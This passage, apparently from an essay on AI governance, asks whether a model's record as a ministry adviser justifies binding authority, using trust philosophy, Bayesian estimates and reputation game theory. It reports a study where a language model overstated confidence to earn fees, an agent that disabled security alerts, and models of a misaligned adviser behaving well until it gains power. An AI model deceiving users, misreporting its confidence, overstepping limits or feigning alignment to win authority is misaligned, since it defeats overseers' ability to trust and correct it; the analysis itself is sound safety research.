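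The first step is about the concept of trust, but the second is about machines, and it could be false of some machines or become false later. Zanotti and colleagues assume the second step is true of current systems and leave future ones aside. Ryan limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks such as detecting insurance fraud. A language model that can both advise on hospitals and draft a tax law is not narrow in this sense, so his argument needs further support before it applies to the ministry's system.

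Feelings, aims and blameworthiness are separable, and the second step also treats them as one. A system might have no feelings but still have aims that consistently steer its behaviour, and it might have aims without being a proper target for blame, as a toddler does. Ryan's case against affective trust depends mainly on whether a system has feelings, which no number of good recommendations could show. But for a patient who wants to know how the system will treat her, a steady aim of protecting her health could provide much of what she wants from goodwill, whether or not the system has feelings.

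Researchers can look for such aims by testing whether a model's preferences are stable. They might ask the ministry's system to choose between keeping a village clinic open and shortening a city waiting list by a month, then repeat the question with the wording and the order of the options changed. If the choice depended on which option came first, there would be little reason to call it a preference.

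The choices should also be consistent with one another. If the system prefers the clinic to the shorter list, and the shorter list to a new scanner, it should prefer the clinic to the scanner. A system that chose by tossing a coin would pass this test three times out of four, but its chance of passing on 20 unrelated sets of three outcomes would be only about 0.3 per cent (0.75 to the power of 20). A system that passed all 20 tests would therefore be very unlikely to be choosing at random.

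Results like these would count against the claim that language models have nothing resembling motives. They would be much weaker evidence of goodwill, since a swindler can have very stable preferences. Researchers would also have to look at what the system preferred and whether it acted accordingly. The system gives up nothing by choosing the clinic on a questionnaire, and training may have rewarded answers that sound kind. It might also want the village to be healthy without giving any weight to the fact that the villagers were counting on it. This would fall short of goodwill in Jones's sense, even if the villagers were just as healthy.

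### Trust without goodwill

Other philosophers reject the first step, that trustworthiness requires motives or obligations. Thi Nguyen thinks people trust something when they rely on it without considering whether it will work. Juri Viehoff's *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) explains that a person with this attitude immediately accepts that the thing will do its job and tends to dismiss questions about whether it will. On Nguyen's account, a climber can trust her rope while knowing that it has no intentions.

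An official who has stopped reading the ministry system's recommendations before signing them trusts the system in Nguyen's sense. By the same account, Kant's neighbours would trust him if they had stopped wondering whether he would appear, though Baier would deny that this was trust. Nguyen describes a real and useful attitude, since nobody could get much done while checking everything. But the fact that the official no longer asks questions isn't evidence that the system deserves her trust.

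Boyd (2024), in *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?*, doubts that people can take an unquestioning attitude to chatbots. Boyd argues that people stop thinking about their alarm clocks because an alarm clock does only what they have set it to do, whereas a chatbot is useful partly because it tells them things they didn't expect. This doesn't seem decisive, because a reader can't predict what an encyclopaedia will say about Bolivia but can still assume without thinking that it will be right. Unpredictable accuracy, rather than unpredictable content, should prevent an unquestioning attitude.

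Boyd suggests that people might instead trust a chatbot because it has no intentions, and so no intention to deceive them. This might appeal to someone who thinks every politician is lying, but Boyd points out that a chatbot can be only as neutral as the material it draws on. Like Ryan, he assumes more or less that AI systems have no motives, but Ryan concludes from this that people can't trust them.

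Juri Viehoff treats the dispute as a choice about which concept of trust is best to have, much as astronomers chose a definition of "planet" in 2006 that excluded Pluto. He thinks a good concept of trust should distinguish trust from reliance, help explain why people cooperate, make sense of how they feel when trust fails, and account for distrust. He compares concepts that apply only to agents against broader ones, such as Nguyen's, and finds neither kind clearly better as long as everyone knows which concept they are using.

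Defenders of the narrower concept say that only agents can betray people. Viehoff replies that trust between people often fails without anyone feeling betrayed. A lecturer whose student misses an online meeting may be only slightly annoyed, but a violinist whose bow fails during a concert may be horrified. He suggests that these cases share the sudden reversal of an expectation. This seems incomplete. A patient would be equally surprised to learn that her clinic had closed because of an arithmetical error or a bribe, but the bribe would give her an additional complaint.

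In practice, people may confuse trust with reliance. Critics such as Ryan worry that people will call a system trustworthy because it is reliable, and then expect it to care about them. Viehoff thinks this confusion may be rarer than the critics suppose, and that people could avoid it by changing how they understand the word "trust" instead of no longer using it for machines.

Viehoff's more important reply is that if people can't trust machines, they can't distrust them either, and can only decline to rely on them. He thinks it is more valuable for people to be able to distrust technology that large companies more or less force them to use, though he admits this is partly an empirical question. His point is especially strong for the bill, because patients under a binding system could not decline to rely on it.

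Zanotti and colleagues propose separate notions of trust for people and for AI. Both require reliability and a further element that gives some assurance to a person who is vulnerable. For people this element might be goodwill or a moral obligation, while for AI it consists of features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. They note that AI systems for detecting skin cancer matched or outperformed doctors in tests, but that some did significantly worse on dark skin.

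A good overall record can hide the same problem in the ministry. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 decisions concerned rural hospitals, and all 30 bad recommendations were among them. The system would be right 97 per cent of the time overall, but only half the time for rural hospitals. This kind of fairness is easier to check than goodwill, which is an advantage of the proposal. But a system could be fair and transparent in every test and still have aims that would lead it to behave differently later.

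In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, Purves, Sturm and Madock model trust in AI on trust in institutions. They want an account of trustworthiness that covers more than full moral agents but excludes mere tools. On their account, a trustworthy AI system is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the situation, and publicly provides evidence of both.

The ministry could test for responsiveness by changing one fact at a time. The system should take into account a change in a town's distance from the nearest hospital, but its recommendation should stay the same if only the town's governing party changes. Purves and colleagues limit their account to systems that inform decisions about whether someone qualifies for a benefit or a harm, such as a disability payment or a prison sentence. Their account therefore covers advice about individuals, but not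 the power to make binding decisions about a hospital budget.

### Trusting the assistant and trusting its developer

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, accept that it may be a category mistake to trust AI on the assumption that it has inner motives and commitments. They still think the concept of trust is useful. People can trust a system indirectly, through those who built or tested it, and many people feel they have a relationship of trust with an AI even though they know it is a machine. AI systems are also too complex and autonomous to be as predictable as reliance assumes, whereas trust involves uncertainty.

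Uncertainty alone isn't enough for trust, since sailors are often uncertain about the weather and don't trust it. But unlike the weather, an AI system can pursue a goal its user never intended, so it makes sense to ask whether the system's goals match the user's.

Manzini and colleagues distinguish trust in competence from trust in alignment, and apply both to the assistant and to its developer. They define alignment as agreement with users' values and interests, which covers both benevolence and integrity in Mayer and colleagues' model. An assistant is trustworthy if it is competent and aligned, and it can be both only if its developer is too.

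| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | It can do what it is supposed to do. | It is aligned with users' values and interests. |
| Developer | It can build an assistant with those capabilities. | It has the competence, motives and commitments to build an aligned assistant. |

A developer with good intentions can still produce a misaligned assistant. Manzini and colleagues imagine a medical assistant trained on an online forum where non-experts discuss their illnesses. Its advice might sound convincing but be unsafe, even though nobody intended that. An assistant can also do exactly what its developer intended and still be badly aligned with its user. For instance, it might book flights and hotels with companies that have paid to be chosen, while the user thinks it is following her preferences. Better engineering would help the medical assistant, but it might only make the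 travel assistant better at steering users toward those companies.

Whether an assistant is actually trustworthy matters most, but users have to act on the evidence they have, so Manzini and colleagues look for evidence at three levels.

Developers should research safety and alignment, test assistants throughout development and monitor them after release. They should also study whether features such as a friendly manner lead people to trust an assistant too much. But complex systems can behave in ways their designers didn't expect, and developers can't foresee everything people will do with them. Assistants also give developers access to sensitive information about users, so users need some assurance about how those developers behave.

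That assurance has to come from the developer's practices. The developer can make claims about its systems that are precise enough for others to disprove, and have the models tested by teams that didn't build them. Manzini and colleagues mention tobacco companies and Volkswagen as firms that betrayed, or appeared to betray, their customers' trust. Internal measures may not be enough, because a company's commercial aims can conflict with its users' interests, and it may have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret.

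Manzini and colleagues therefore want outside bodies, such as regulators and independent auditors, to check the developer's monitoring, hold the developer to account and give users a way to seek redress. This becomes harder when one company builds the underlying model and another turns it into a product, since each may lack information or control that the other has. All six researchers worked at Google or its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, so they were recommending outside supervision of their own industry.

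The more evidence people have, the less they need to trust, and in some cases documentation can largely replace trust in the developer. People can then rely largely on their confidence in outside rules and checks. Manzini and colleagues don't think evidence can remove all uncertainty about systems this complex, so it can indicate trustworthiness but not prove it.

For the ministry, the 970 good recommendations are mostly evidence of the assistant's competence, which is one of the four conditions. Test results from the developer could give some evidence about alignment. An auditor with access to the developer's accounts could find out whether it also takes money from scanner manufacturers.

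The account is about users, so it needs an important change before it can apply to authority. Under the bill, the user would be the ministry, not the people who had to live with the decisions. A system perfectly aligned with the ministry's interests might neglect a region whose votes the government doesn't need. Alignment would have to mean agreement with the interests of everyone who must obey, and those interests conflict. Manzini and colleagues leave open whose interests and values an assistant should align with.

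### If machines can only be relied on

If Ryan is right that people can only rely on machines, not trust them, Parliament might conclude that authority requires trust and reject the bill, however good the system's record becomes. Patients would then get worse decisions if officials often overruled the system when it was right.

Requiring trust might also rule out human government. If Hardin is right that most citizens can't trust a large modern state, then no ministry has the trust that authority is supposed to need. An opponent of the bill could follow Faulkner and say that citizens trust officials by expecting them to do what they ought to. She would then have to show that a machine can't be under an obligation in the relevant sense, which seems plausible for present systems but may not stay true. Her argument would also exclude every machine for the same reason, whether it had passed every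 audit or taken bribes.

Alternatively, parliament might decide that authority requires only reliance, not trust. Drivers have a duty to stop at a red light, though nobody thinks the light has goodwill toward them. But the light has almost no discretion, and the duty to obey it comes from the law, not from its competence. Estlund's objection therefore still applies, because reliability gives neither an economist nor an AI system the right to rule.

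Reliance is safe only while the conditions that produce the good behaviour last. The women who work for the sexist employer can rely on him while he faces the threat of legal sanctions, but they would be unwise to support a law that exempted him because of his good record. If reliance is all that authority requires, the ministry has to find out what the system's good behaviour depends on before removing anyone's power to refuse. Even if the system continued to make good decisions most of the time, patients would lose any claim to consideration from it when it got one wrong.

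Ryan and Pepijn Al would place trust in the people who build and use the system. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, develop a similar idea from Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people are persons through their relationships with others. They argue that trust in AI is trust in the relationships that the technology mediates, and that a system can't gain it just by meeting standards. They want developers to work with communities over the long term. For example, the ministry's developer might meet rural patients regularly and change the system based on what they say.

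This would give patients someone who could respond to their trust and answer for betraying it. It would also mean admitting that the bill gives power to people whom patients did not elect, some of whom work for a private company. If the developer's engineers decided how the system weighed rural births against city scans, patients would be obeying those engineers, and calling the system an impartial machine would hide this.

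A patient who trusts an AI system because she trusts its developer must also believe that the developer gave the system the aims it intended. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that the developer means well, and thinks a well-meaning developer has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at this. She can then be only 72 per cent sure that both are true. Getting to know the engineers better might raise the first figure to 99 per cent, but she would still be only about 79 per cent sure of both. To be much surer, she would need evidence about the system itself.

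## What a record of good advice can and cannot prove

The ministry's evidence about the system itself consists of 1,000 recommendations and their outcomes. Using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the ministry can reach a firm conclusion about the system's skill, but its conclusion about the system's alignment could be almost anything, depending on a number it doesn't know. The ministry's starting figures are only illustrative, and a real ministry would have to defend each of them.

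### Skill

Suppose that before seeing the record the ministry thinks every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. After 970 successes in 1,000 decisions, it should expect a success rate of (970 + 1) ÷ (1,000 + 2), or about 96.9 per cent. The true rate very probably lies between about 96 and 98 per cent. The starting assumption makes little difference. A sceptic who began as if she had already seen ten successes and ten failures would still estimate about 96 per cent.

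The ministry can therefore expect about 31 bad decisions in the next 1,000, if those 1,000 resemble the last 1,000. The calculation does not apply to work the system has never done, such as choosing which hospitals to consider.

### Alignment

For simplicity, suppose that the system is either aligned or has an aim that would lead it to abuse power. The ministry starts out 80 per cent sure that the system is aligned, based on what it knows about the developer and its tests.

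A misaligned adviser might give itself away, perhaps by recommending a useless scanner from a manufacturer that pays its developer. Call the chance that it does so on any one decision r, and assume that an aligned adviser never does. A misaligned adviser then has a chance of (1 − r)^1,000 of getting through 1,000 decisions undetected. If nobody has caught the system in a betrayal, the probability that it is aligned is

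0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − r)^1,000).

| r | Chance that a misaligned adviser stays undetected for 1,000 decisions | Probability of alignment after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.8 |
| 0.001 | 37% | 0.916 |
| 0.0025 | 8% | about 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.004% | above 0.9999 |

If a misaligned adviser would never reveal itself (r = 0), the ministry has learned nothing about the system's aims from years of good advice. If it would reveal itself in one of every hundred decisions on average, the ministry can be almost certain from the same record that the system is not misaligned.

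How sure the ministry needs to be depends on what it could lose. Suppose that giving authority to a misaligned system would do 50 times as much harm as giving it to an aligned one would do good. Granting authority is then worthwhile only if the probability of alignment is above 50/51, or about 0.98, which requires r to be at least about 0.0025. The ministry starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favor of alignment and needs 50 to 1, so a clean record has to be 12.5 times as likely from an aligned adviser as from a misaligned one.

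Taking advice from a system requires much less certainty than giving it authority, because officials can refuse advice. If taking advice from a misaligned system would do only three times as much harm as good advice does good, the threshold is a 3/4 probability that the system is aligned. The ministry's estimate was already above that before it saw any recommendations.

The record also has to come from the system that will hold power. If the developer has replaced the model several times and the current one made only the last 100 recommendations, the probability of alignment is only 0.84 when r is 0.0025.

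### Why the record can't supply r

The ministry could estimate skill from the record, but it can't estimate r that way, because r describes how a misaligned adviser would behave and the ministry doesn't know whether its adviser is misaligned. Both an aligned system and a misaligned one that never slips would show no betrayals in 1,000 decisions.

Pavesi (2017) describes this problem with human experts. If a biased expert gives the same truthful advice as an unbiased one, the client can't learn anything from it about the expert's integrity. But if biased experts tend to recommend a tax break for a particular industry regardless of their information, a client who hears that recommendation has reason to doubt the expert. In this second case, the client gets worse advice but learns more about which experts to keep.

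A ministry that doesn't know r can assign probabilities to several values. Suppose it thinks that a misaligned adviser is equally likely to have an r of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. After 1,000 clean decisions, the probability of alignment is about 0.90. If the system is misaligned, the chance that it is the kind that never gives itself away has risen from 33 to 73 per cent, because the other kinds would probably have been caught by then.

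Waiting longer would help only up to a point. Because the ministry assigns a third of its initial probability of misalignment to advisers that never slip, the probability of alignment can't rise above 0.923, even after a million good recommendations. To reach 0.98 from the record alone, the ministry would have to be at least 92 per cent sure that a misaligned adviser would eventually slip. It would need other evidence for that confidence, such as research on how misaligned systems behave.

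### Mistakes and bad will

An opponent of the bill can treat the system's 30 pieces of bad advice as evidence of betrayal only if bad will makes such errors more likely. An honest adviser that is right 97 per cent of the time gets about 30 decisions in 1,000 wrong. If a misaligned adviser makes honest errors at the same rate, the 30 errors are not evidence of which kind of adviser the ministry has.

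The ministry may learn more from the pattern of the errors. Suppose it buys from ten manufacturers, and each would profit from about a tenth of any honest mistakes. If all 30 errors were honest, about three should favour the manufacturer that pays the developer. If 12 did, the ministry should be alarmed, because chance alone would produce 12 or more less than once in 60,000 times.

A careful adviser could avoid such an obvious pattern. Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* studies insiders whose private information is imperfect. Because even an honest insider is sometimes wrong, the public has trouble telling lies from errors, and an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

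The same thing could happen to the ministry. Suppose an aligned system makes 30 mistakes per 1,000 decisions, and a misaligned one makes the same mistakes plus five deliberate betrayals that look just like them. Even if the ministry knew both error rates exactly, seeing 30 bad recommendations in 1,000 decisions would raise the probability of alignment only from 0.8 to about 0.86. If the ministry could tell betrayals from mistakes, finding no betrayals would raise it to 0.998.

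A strong reputation for skill can make this worse. *Too good to be truthful* (Schottmüller, 2016) models a client who doesn't know whether an adviser is competent, and an adviser who sometimes earns a bonus by recommending the wrong option. An adviser whose competence is in doubt has to be careful, because one bad outcome may get him fired, but one with an excellent reputation can take the bonus and blame bad luck. The client therefore has reason to fire advisers who seem incompetent and, with some probability, those who seem extremely competent, and he values an adviser most when he is unsure of the adviser's competence.

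Schottmüller gives the example of Jack Grubman, a financial analyst who recommended AT&T shares as part of a plan to get his children into a prestigious New York preschool. American regulators banned him from the industry for life in 2003. Investors apparently still thought he was competent, because a company's share price rose after it hired him as a consultant a year later.

The ministry's adviser has plenty of this protection. After 970 successes in 1,000, one more failure lowers its expected success rate by a tenth of a percentage point. After nine successes in ten, a failure would lower it by more than six points. Schottmüller's model shows why a good record of skill does little to protect a client from a disloyal adviser. It doesn't show that skilled advisers are disloyal, because he assumes that the adviser's interests differ from the client's.

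### The enemy who gives good advice

So far r has been a fixed chance, like the chance that a machine part will fail, but an adviser with aims of its own might choose when to betray its client. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models a client who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the client wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. An adviser becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and Sobel also describes when an adviser benefits from exploiting the reputation this builds. *Honestly Dishonest* summarises the model as showing that even enemies can be truthful because they want to look like friends.

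An example with two decisions shows how this works. The ministry thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its adviser is a friend. The first decision is worth 1. If the ministry follows good advice, it gains 1 and an enemy loses 1, while bad advice has the opposite effect. The ministry then finds out whether the advice was good. The second decision works the same way but is worth 10. The ministry will ignore an adviser that has already betrayed it.

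An enemy that betrays the ministry at once gains 1 and then nothing. If it gives good advice first, it loses 1 but keeps the ministry's trust, so it can betray the ministry on the second decision and gain 10, for a total of 9. Every enemy will therefore give good advice first, just as every friend does, so the ministry's estimate stays at 80 per cent.

If the second decision were worth only 1.5, an enemy that waited would end up with 0.5, so it would take the 1 from the first decision instead. Good advice on the first decision would then prove that the adviser was a friend. In this game an enemy waits whenever the later decision is worth more than twice the present one, so a good record is weaker evidence of friendship when it leads to influence over more valuable decisions.

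But the ministry can refuse to take the second step. Suppose that step is passing the bill, and that the ministry would gain 1 if the adviser is a friend but lose 50 to the adviser if it is an enemy. The ministry won't pass the bill on an 80 per cent chance that the adviser is a friend. If every enemy gave good advice at the first step, the chance would stay at 80 per cent and the ministry would refuse, so an enemy would do better to give bad advice and take its 1 immediately. But if every enemy did that, good advice would prove that the adviser is a friend and the ministry would pass the bill, so an enemy would do better to give good advice and wait for the 50.

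The only stable outcome lies in between. An enemy gives good advice 8 per cent of the time, which brings a ministry that receives good advice exactly to its threshold of 50/51. The ministry then passes the bill only 4 per cent of the time, so an enemy that waits can expect −1 + 0.04 × 50 = 1, the same as it would get by betraying the ministry immediately. Parliaments don't pass laws at random, but it is still reasonable to conclude that good advice is better evidence when the adviser has little hope of gaining power by it. Once ministers announce that a good record will earn the system authority, its later good advice becomes weaker evidence that it deserves that authority.

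*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) works through a longer example about filling an office rather than taking advice. A board has to fill a post, such as the chairmanship of a trade union club, five times in a row. A dull candidate is always worth 0.5 to the board. An abler one is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board likes and 0 if he follows the other. The board thinks there is only a one in three chance that he shares its preferences, so it would choose the dull candidate if it were filling the post only once.

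Over five terms, the board can do better by choosing the more capable man, even if he secretly prefers the other policy. In the equilibrium that Salonen and Wiberg describe (a set of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own), a man who prefers the other policy follows the board's for three terms, follows it with a probability of one half in the fourth, and follows his own in the fifth. After he has followed the board's policy for three terms, the board still puts the chance that he shares its preferences at one in three. If he follows it again in the fourth, the board raises that estimate to one in two.

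The board isn't foolish to appoint him, since it gets three good terms from someone who may disagree with it. In Sobel's theory, reputation similarly justifies long-term arrangements without binding contracts. The ministry can likewise get years of excellent advice from an enemy. The ministry makes a mistake only if it treats those years as proof of friendship and gives up the power to end the arrangement.

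Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) observe that in models like Sobel's, an agent typically builds trust early and later exploits it, which destroys the trust. They study a spy who delays acting on secret information so that the target thinks the spy is ignorant and acts more openly. An AI system could similarly hide an ability, and the ministry's record would then understate its skill as well as overstate its loyalty.

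Raising the stakes gradually helps, mainly by encouraging good behavior rather than by exposing people with bad intentions. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models an adviser who tells a decision-maker what it knows for as long as she acts as an unbiased person would. If their interests may differ greatly, the best arrangement for both starts with small decisions and moves on to larger ones. A biased decision-maker then has a reason to behave well early on, because more important decisions are still to come. She does so only some of the time, and each unbiased choice improves her reputation a little. She loses that reason at the last and largest decision, because no later decisions depend on her reputation.

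### The friend who gives bad advice

Well-meaning advisers can also distort their advice. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) imagines a social scientist advising a policy maker. She isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to address racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and discount her advice on everything else. She may therefore recommend affirmative action against her own judgment so that people will listen to her later.

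In the model, a good adviser wants what the decision-maker wants, while a bad one always pushes in a known direction. Suppose the ministry suspects its system of favouring scanners. The ministry is 80 per cent sure that the system is good. The system's information about whether a hospital needs a scanner is right three times in four. A bad system recommends a scanner whenever its information supports one, and half the time when it doesn't.

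Under Morris's formulas, the probability that the system is good falls from 0.8 to 0.77 even if it recommends a scanner and proves right, because a bad system recommends scanners more often. If it recommends a scanner and proves wrong, the probability falls to 0.62. If it recommends against a scanner, the probability rises to 0.89, whether it proves right or wrong.

A good system that wants to keep its influence therefore has a reason to advise against scanners that patients need. The ministry can anticipate this, but then it learns less from advice against scanners. Morris shows that if future decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the first round of advice conveys no information.

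Reputation can still help, because a bad adviser may give less biased advice to look good, and the decision-maker may learn which kind of adviser he has. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm done by good advisers who hold back. The harm also depends on the suspected bias having a known direction. If the bad adviser is a complete enemy, as in Sobel's model, the good adviser has no reason to lie, because telling the truth never makes it look bad.

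So the ministry's adviser may have a spotless record partly because it avoids controversial recommendations. That would be a fault even in a system that cared about patients. The fault might disappear once the system held power and no longer needed to persuade anyone, so the record could make a good system look slightly worse than it would be then.

### The Confidence Game

Sobel and Morris each treat the adviser's honesty as the main thing the client doesn't know. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) also make the client uncertain about the adviser's ability, and they test their theory on a language model.

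A user has a series of tasks. She can do each one herself, which takes effort but always works, or pay an AI agent a fee to try, even if it fails. Suppose success is worth 100 to her, avoiding the effort is worth 40, and the fee is 20. She should delegate only if the agent has more than an 80 per cent chance of success. The agent knows whether each task is easy or hard for it, and reports high or low confidence. An able agent finds more tasks easy. An honest agent reports its true confidence, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most in fees.

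Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by all agents is not an equilibrium in either round of their two-round game. If the user believed that all agents were honest, she would attribute any failure after a confident report to bad luck. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence in a hard task, collect the fee and lose nothing when it failed.

Like Schottmüller's adviser, a strategic agent can misbehave more when it has a good reputation. If the user trusts it enough to forgive a failure, it always claims high confidence, even on hard tasks. If one failure would end her trust, it has to weigh today's fee against the next one. Suppose it fails at 80 per cent of hard tasks. It will always bluff if today's fee matters to it more than 0.8 times as much as the next. Otherwise it will bluff only some of the time, and more often the more honest and able the user thinks it is.

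Arghal and colleagues tested whether a language model would act like this by putting it in the agent's role and telling it its true chance of success on each task, so any exaggeration came from the incentives and not from poor self-knowledge. Across 100 combinations of reputation and patience, the model claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It hardly ever understated its confidence on easy tasks.

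In situations where a perfect strategist would always have bluffed, the model bluffed about 72 per cent of the time. It seems to have underestimated its standing with the user, estimating a 68 per cent chance that she would accept a confident report when she was certain to. But in 95 per cent of cases, its choice was consistent with its own estimates of what each report would earn.

In a second experiment, the model answered real multiple-choice mathematics questions and had to estimate its chances of being right. When asked directly, it was already overconfident, with an average confidence of 82 per cent and an accuracy of 73 per cent. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 points to 19. When the model claimed at least 90 per cent confidence, it was right 87 per cent of the time outside the game but only 74 per cent inside it.

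Arghal and colleagues then calculated that a user who took the reports in the first experiment at face value would lose 68 per cent of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Because 71 per cent of that loss came from information that the reports no longer contained, even a user who fully understood the agent's strategy would lose about 48 per cent of the possible gains.

A larger share of able agents reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. If every agent were strategic, a user who believed their reports would do better with no agent unless more than 64 per cent of them were highly able. Even if all of them were, she would lose 36 per cent of the possible gains. Suspicion can also do harm. When more than about 73 per cent of agents were able, the trusting user did better than a sophisticated one who started with mistaken beliefs about them, because the sophisticated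 user rejected too many agents that deserved the work.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The mathematics covers only two rounds, two levels of ability and two possible reports. The user updates her beliefs perfectly but never delegates a task just to learn about the agent. She sees how well the agent performs only when she delegates. The proofs also leave out some possible equilibria, such as those in which able and less able strategic agents report differently. The experiments used a formula in place of a human user.

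Unlike that user, the ministry's officials can often check advice they didn't follow. But the payment rule may be realistic if the developer earns a fee for each decision. Arghal and colleagues note that training on human feedback can produce manipulative behaviour even if nobody deliberately gives a system the aim of earning more. The experiment shows that a language model can distort its advice when the incentives favour doing so, but not how often the ministry's system, which does different work under different instructions, has done the same.

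### Are AI systems strategists?

Supporters of the bill can reply that most AI systems are nothing like Sobel's enemy. A model that has no memory of its earlier recommendations hardly seems able to plan a betrayal four years ahead. If it has a bad aim, it will probably act on it whenever it can, and officials will notice.

This is a serious reply, and it changes the numbers. Suppose that only 5 per cent of misaligned systems are strategists that never slip, and that the rest give themselves away once in 100 decisions on average. After 1,000 clean decisions, the probability of alignment is about 0.988, which is above the threshold. If 10 per cent are strategists, it is 0.976, which is below it. The case for the bill would then depend on whether strategists make up less than 8 per cent of misaligned systems, and nobody can find that out from a single system's good advice.

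A system also doesn't need a long memory to behave like an enemy. It only needs to respond differently when people can no longer refuse its decisions, which it might be able to tell from its current instructions. Experiments can test whether existing systems behave differently when they think they are unobserved or in control.

A system can be dangerous without being strategic. The ministry's adviser might have learned from hospital records to neglect people who never go to hospital. If all 1,000 proposals concerned hospital patients, that flaw could not appear, so r was 0 even though the system hid nothing. Training can also give a model a clean record that it never tried to get. If developers keep adjusting the model until graders approve of its advice, they may remove the faults that graders can see and leave the others.

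The reply therefore answers the fear of a patient conspirator better than it answers the more general worry that the ministry has checked only where faults were unlikely to appear.

### Advice against the adviser's interest

A better record would consist of decisions on which an aligned and a misaligned adviser would probably have disagreed. If honest advice was also the most profitable advice in 990 of the 1,000 decisions, those 990 are evidence that the system is skilled, but they are almost no evidence that it is aligned. The ministry would learn more about alignment from the other ten. In one of them, for example, the system might have recommended cancelling a service that its own developer sells, when a biased recommendation to renew would have earned the developer millions and probably gone unnoticed.

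In the right circumstances, four such cases could provide stronger evidence of alignment than the other 996 recommendations. Suppose an aligned system would give the right advice in 97 per cent of them, and a misaligned one would forgo the profit only half the time. The aligned system is then nearly twice as likely to give the right advice in any one case, and about 14 times as likely to give it in four in a row. Four correct recommendations would raise the ministry's confidence that the system is aligned from 80 per cent to just over 98, while three would leave it just short of its threshold.

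*The Confidence Game* contains a similar signal. When all strategic agents claim high confidence, an agent that admits it will probably fail gives up its fee, and the user concludes that it is honest. She will then certainly hire it next time, so a patient agent may admit likely failure in order to profit later. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) found similar behavior in people. In its experiment, leaders advised followers on a joint investment that was often better for the leader than for the followers. The leaders protected their credibility by passing up potentially profitable chances to recommend investing.

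The sacrifice therefore has to be large compared with what the adviser could gain from being trusted. In the game with two decisions, an enemy would give good advice on the first only if the second was worth more than twice as much. To expose an enemy before a decision worth 10, a ministry would need to test it on one worth more than 5. Control of a health budget for many years is worth far more than any single recommendation about a scanner, so a patient enemy could gain by passing almost any test that a sensible ministry would set.

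It also matters whose interests the advice harms. Advice that costs the developer money is evidence that the system isn't working only for the developer. But a system that aimed to make more of the ministry's decisions itself would lose nothing by giving such advice, and might benefit from a reputation for independence. The ministry could test for that aim by looking for cases where the system recommended leaving a decision to local doctors, or pointed out that a cheaper program could do part of its job. Even these cases would be weak evidence if the system had been trained to sound modest and officials never acted on these recommendations.

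In Morris's model, the problem arises because nobody can verify the adviser's information, which suggests another way to learn more from the record. If an adviser can prove afterwards what it knew, concern for its reputation can keep it honest. The ministry could ask the system to state its evidence for each recommendation before the outcome is known, in a form that outside experts can check. The experts could then distinguish some lies from mistakes, which would make betrayals easier to detect and a clean record more informative.

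The ministry could also remove some of the temptation. Benabou and Laroque conclude that restrictions on insider trading may be needed where honesty is hard to verify. Parliament could ban the developer from taking money from any company that sells to the ministry. Good advice would then be weaker evidence that the system could resist that temptation, but patients would need such evidence less while the ban held.

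## Whether good conduct as an adviser carries over to power

Even if the ministry could be certain that its adviser had been honest in all 1,000 decisions, Parliament would still have to predict how the system would behave in a different job, possibly after an update.

Before it saw any advice, the ministry was 80 per cent sure that the system was aligned, and it needed to be about 98 per cent sure to justify the bill. A perfect record would make the ministry certain of alignment if conduct as an adviser carries over to power, but would leave it only 80 per cent sure if it doesn't. Even a perfect record would therefore justify the bill only if the ministry were at least 90 per cent sure that conduct carries over (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98).

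### A different job

Some of an AI system's record as an adviser clearly carries over to power. For example, predicting how many people will want a flu vaccine takes the same skill whether or not anyone can refuse the system's vaccine order.

Conduct is harder to predict, because an aim that makes a system a good adviser may make it difficult to work with in another job. For example, a system that training has made very persistent would finish its task as an adviser by writing a thorough recommendation. If its task were to get a clinic built, both a planning objection and the official who raised it would be obstacles to finishing.

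Power also makes small misunderstandings more serious. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent thought this included monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. If an adviser had misread its instructions this way, it would have made an odd recommendation, and an official would have ignored it.

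Officials drafted every proposal, so nobody ever asked the system to choose between a sensible plan and an outrageous one. A system that would abuse power could still have a clean record as an adviser if that role gave it no opportunity to do so.

### Promoting a person and updating a model

Governments regularly promote human advisers, and the new job is often just as different from the old one. A good surgeon may make a poor hospital manager, and some people become arrogant once nobody can contradict them. But a promoted adviser keeps the same memories, habits and conscience. Her colleagues have also seen her tired, angry and tempted, and there is long experience of how promotion affects people.

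After an update, a model may share little with its predecessor except the name. OpenAI published a separate set of safety evaluations for the update described in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which came out on 7 October, and the list in OpenAI's *Deployment safety* includes another update to Luna dated 29 October. The separate evaluations suggest that one round of tests is not enough for every model with the same name.

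The old version's record is still some evidence about the new one, because a developer usually builds both with much the same methods and data. The ministry would be like an employer hiring a nurse from a school whose last graduate was excellent, who knows more about the school than about the nurse. OpenAI warns that evidence that established confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

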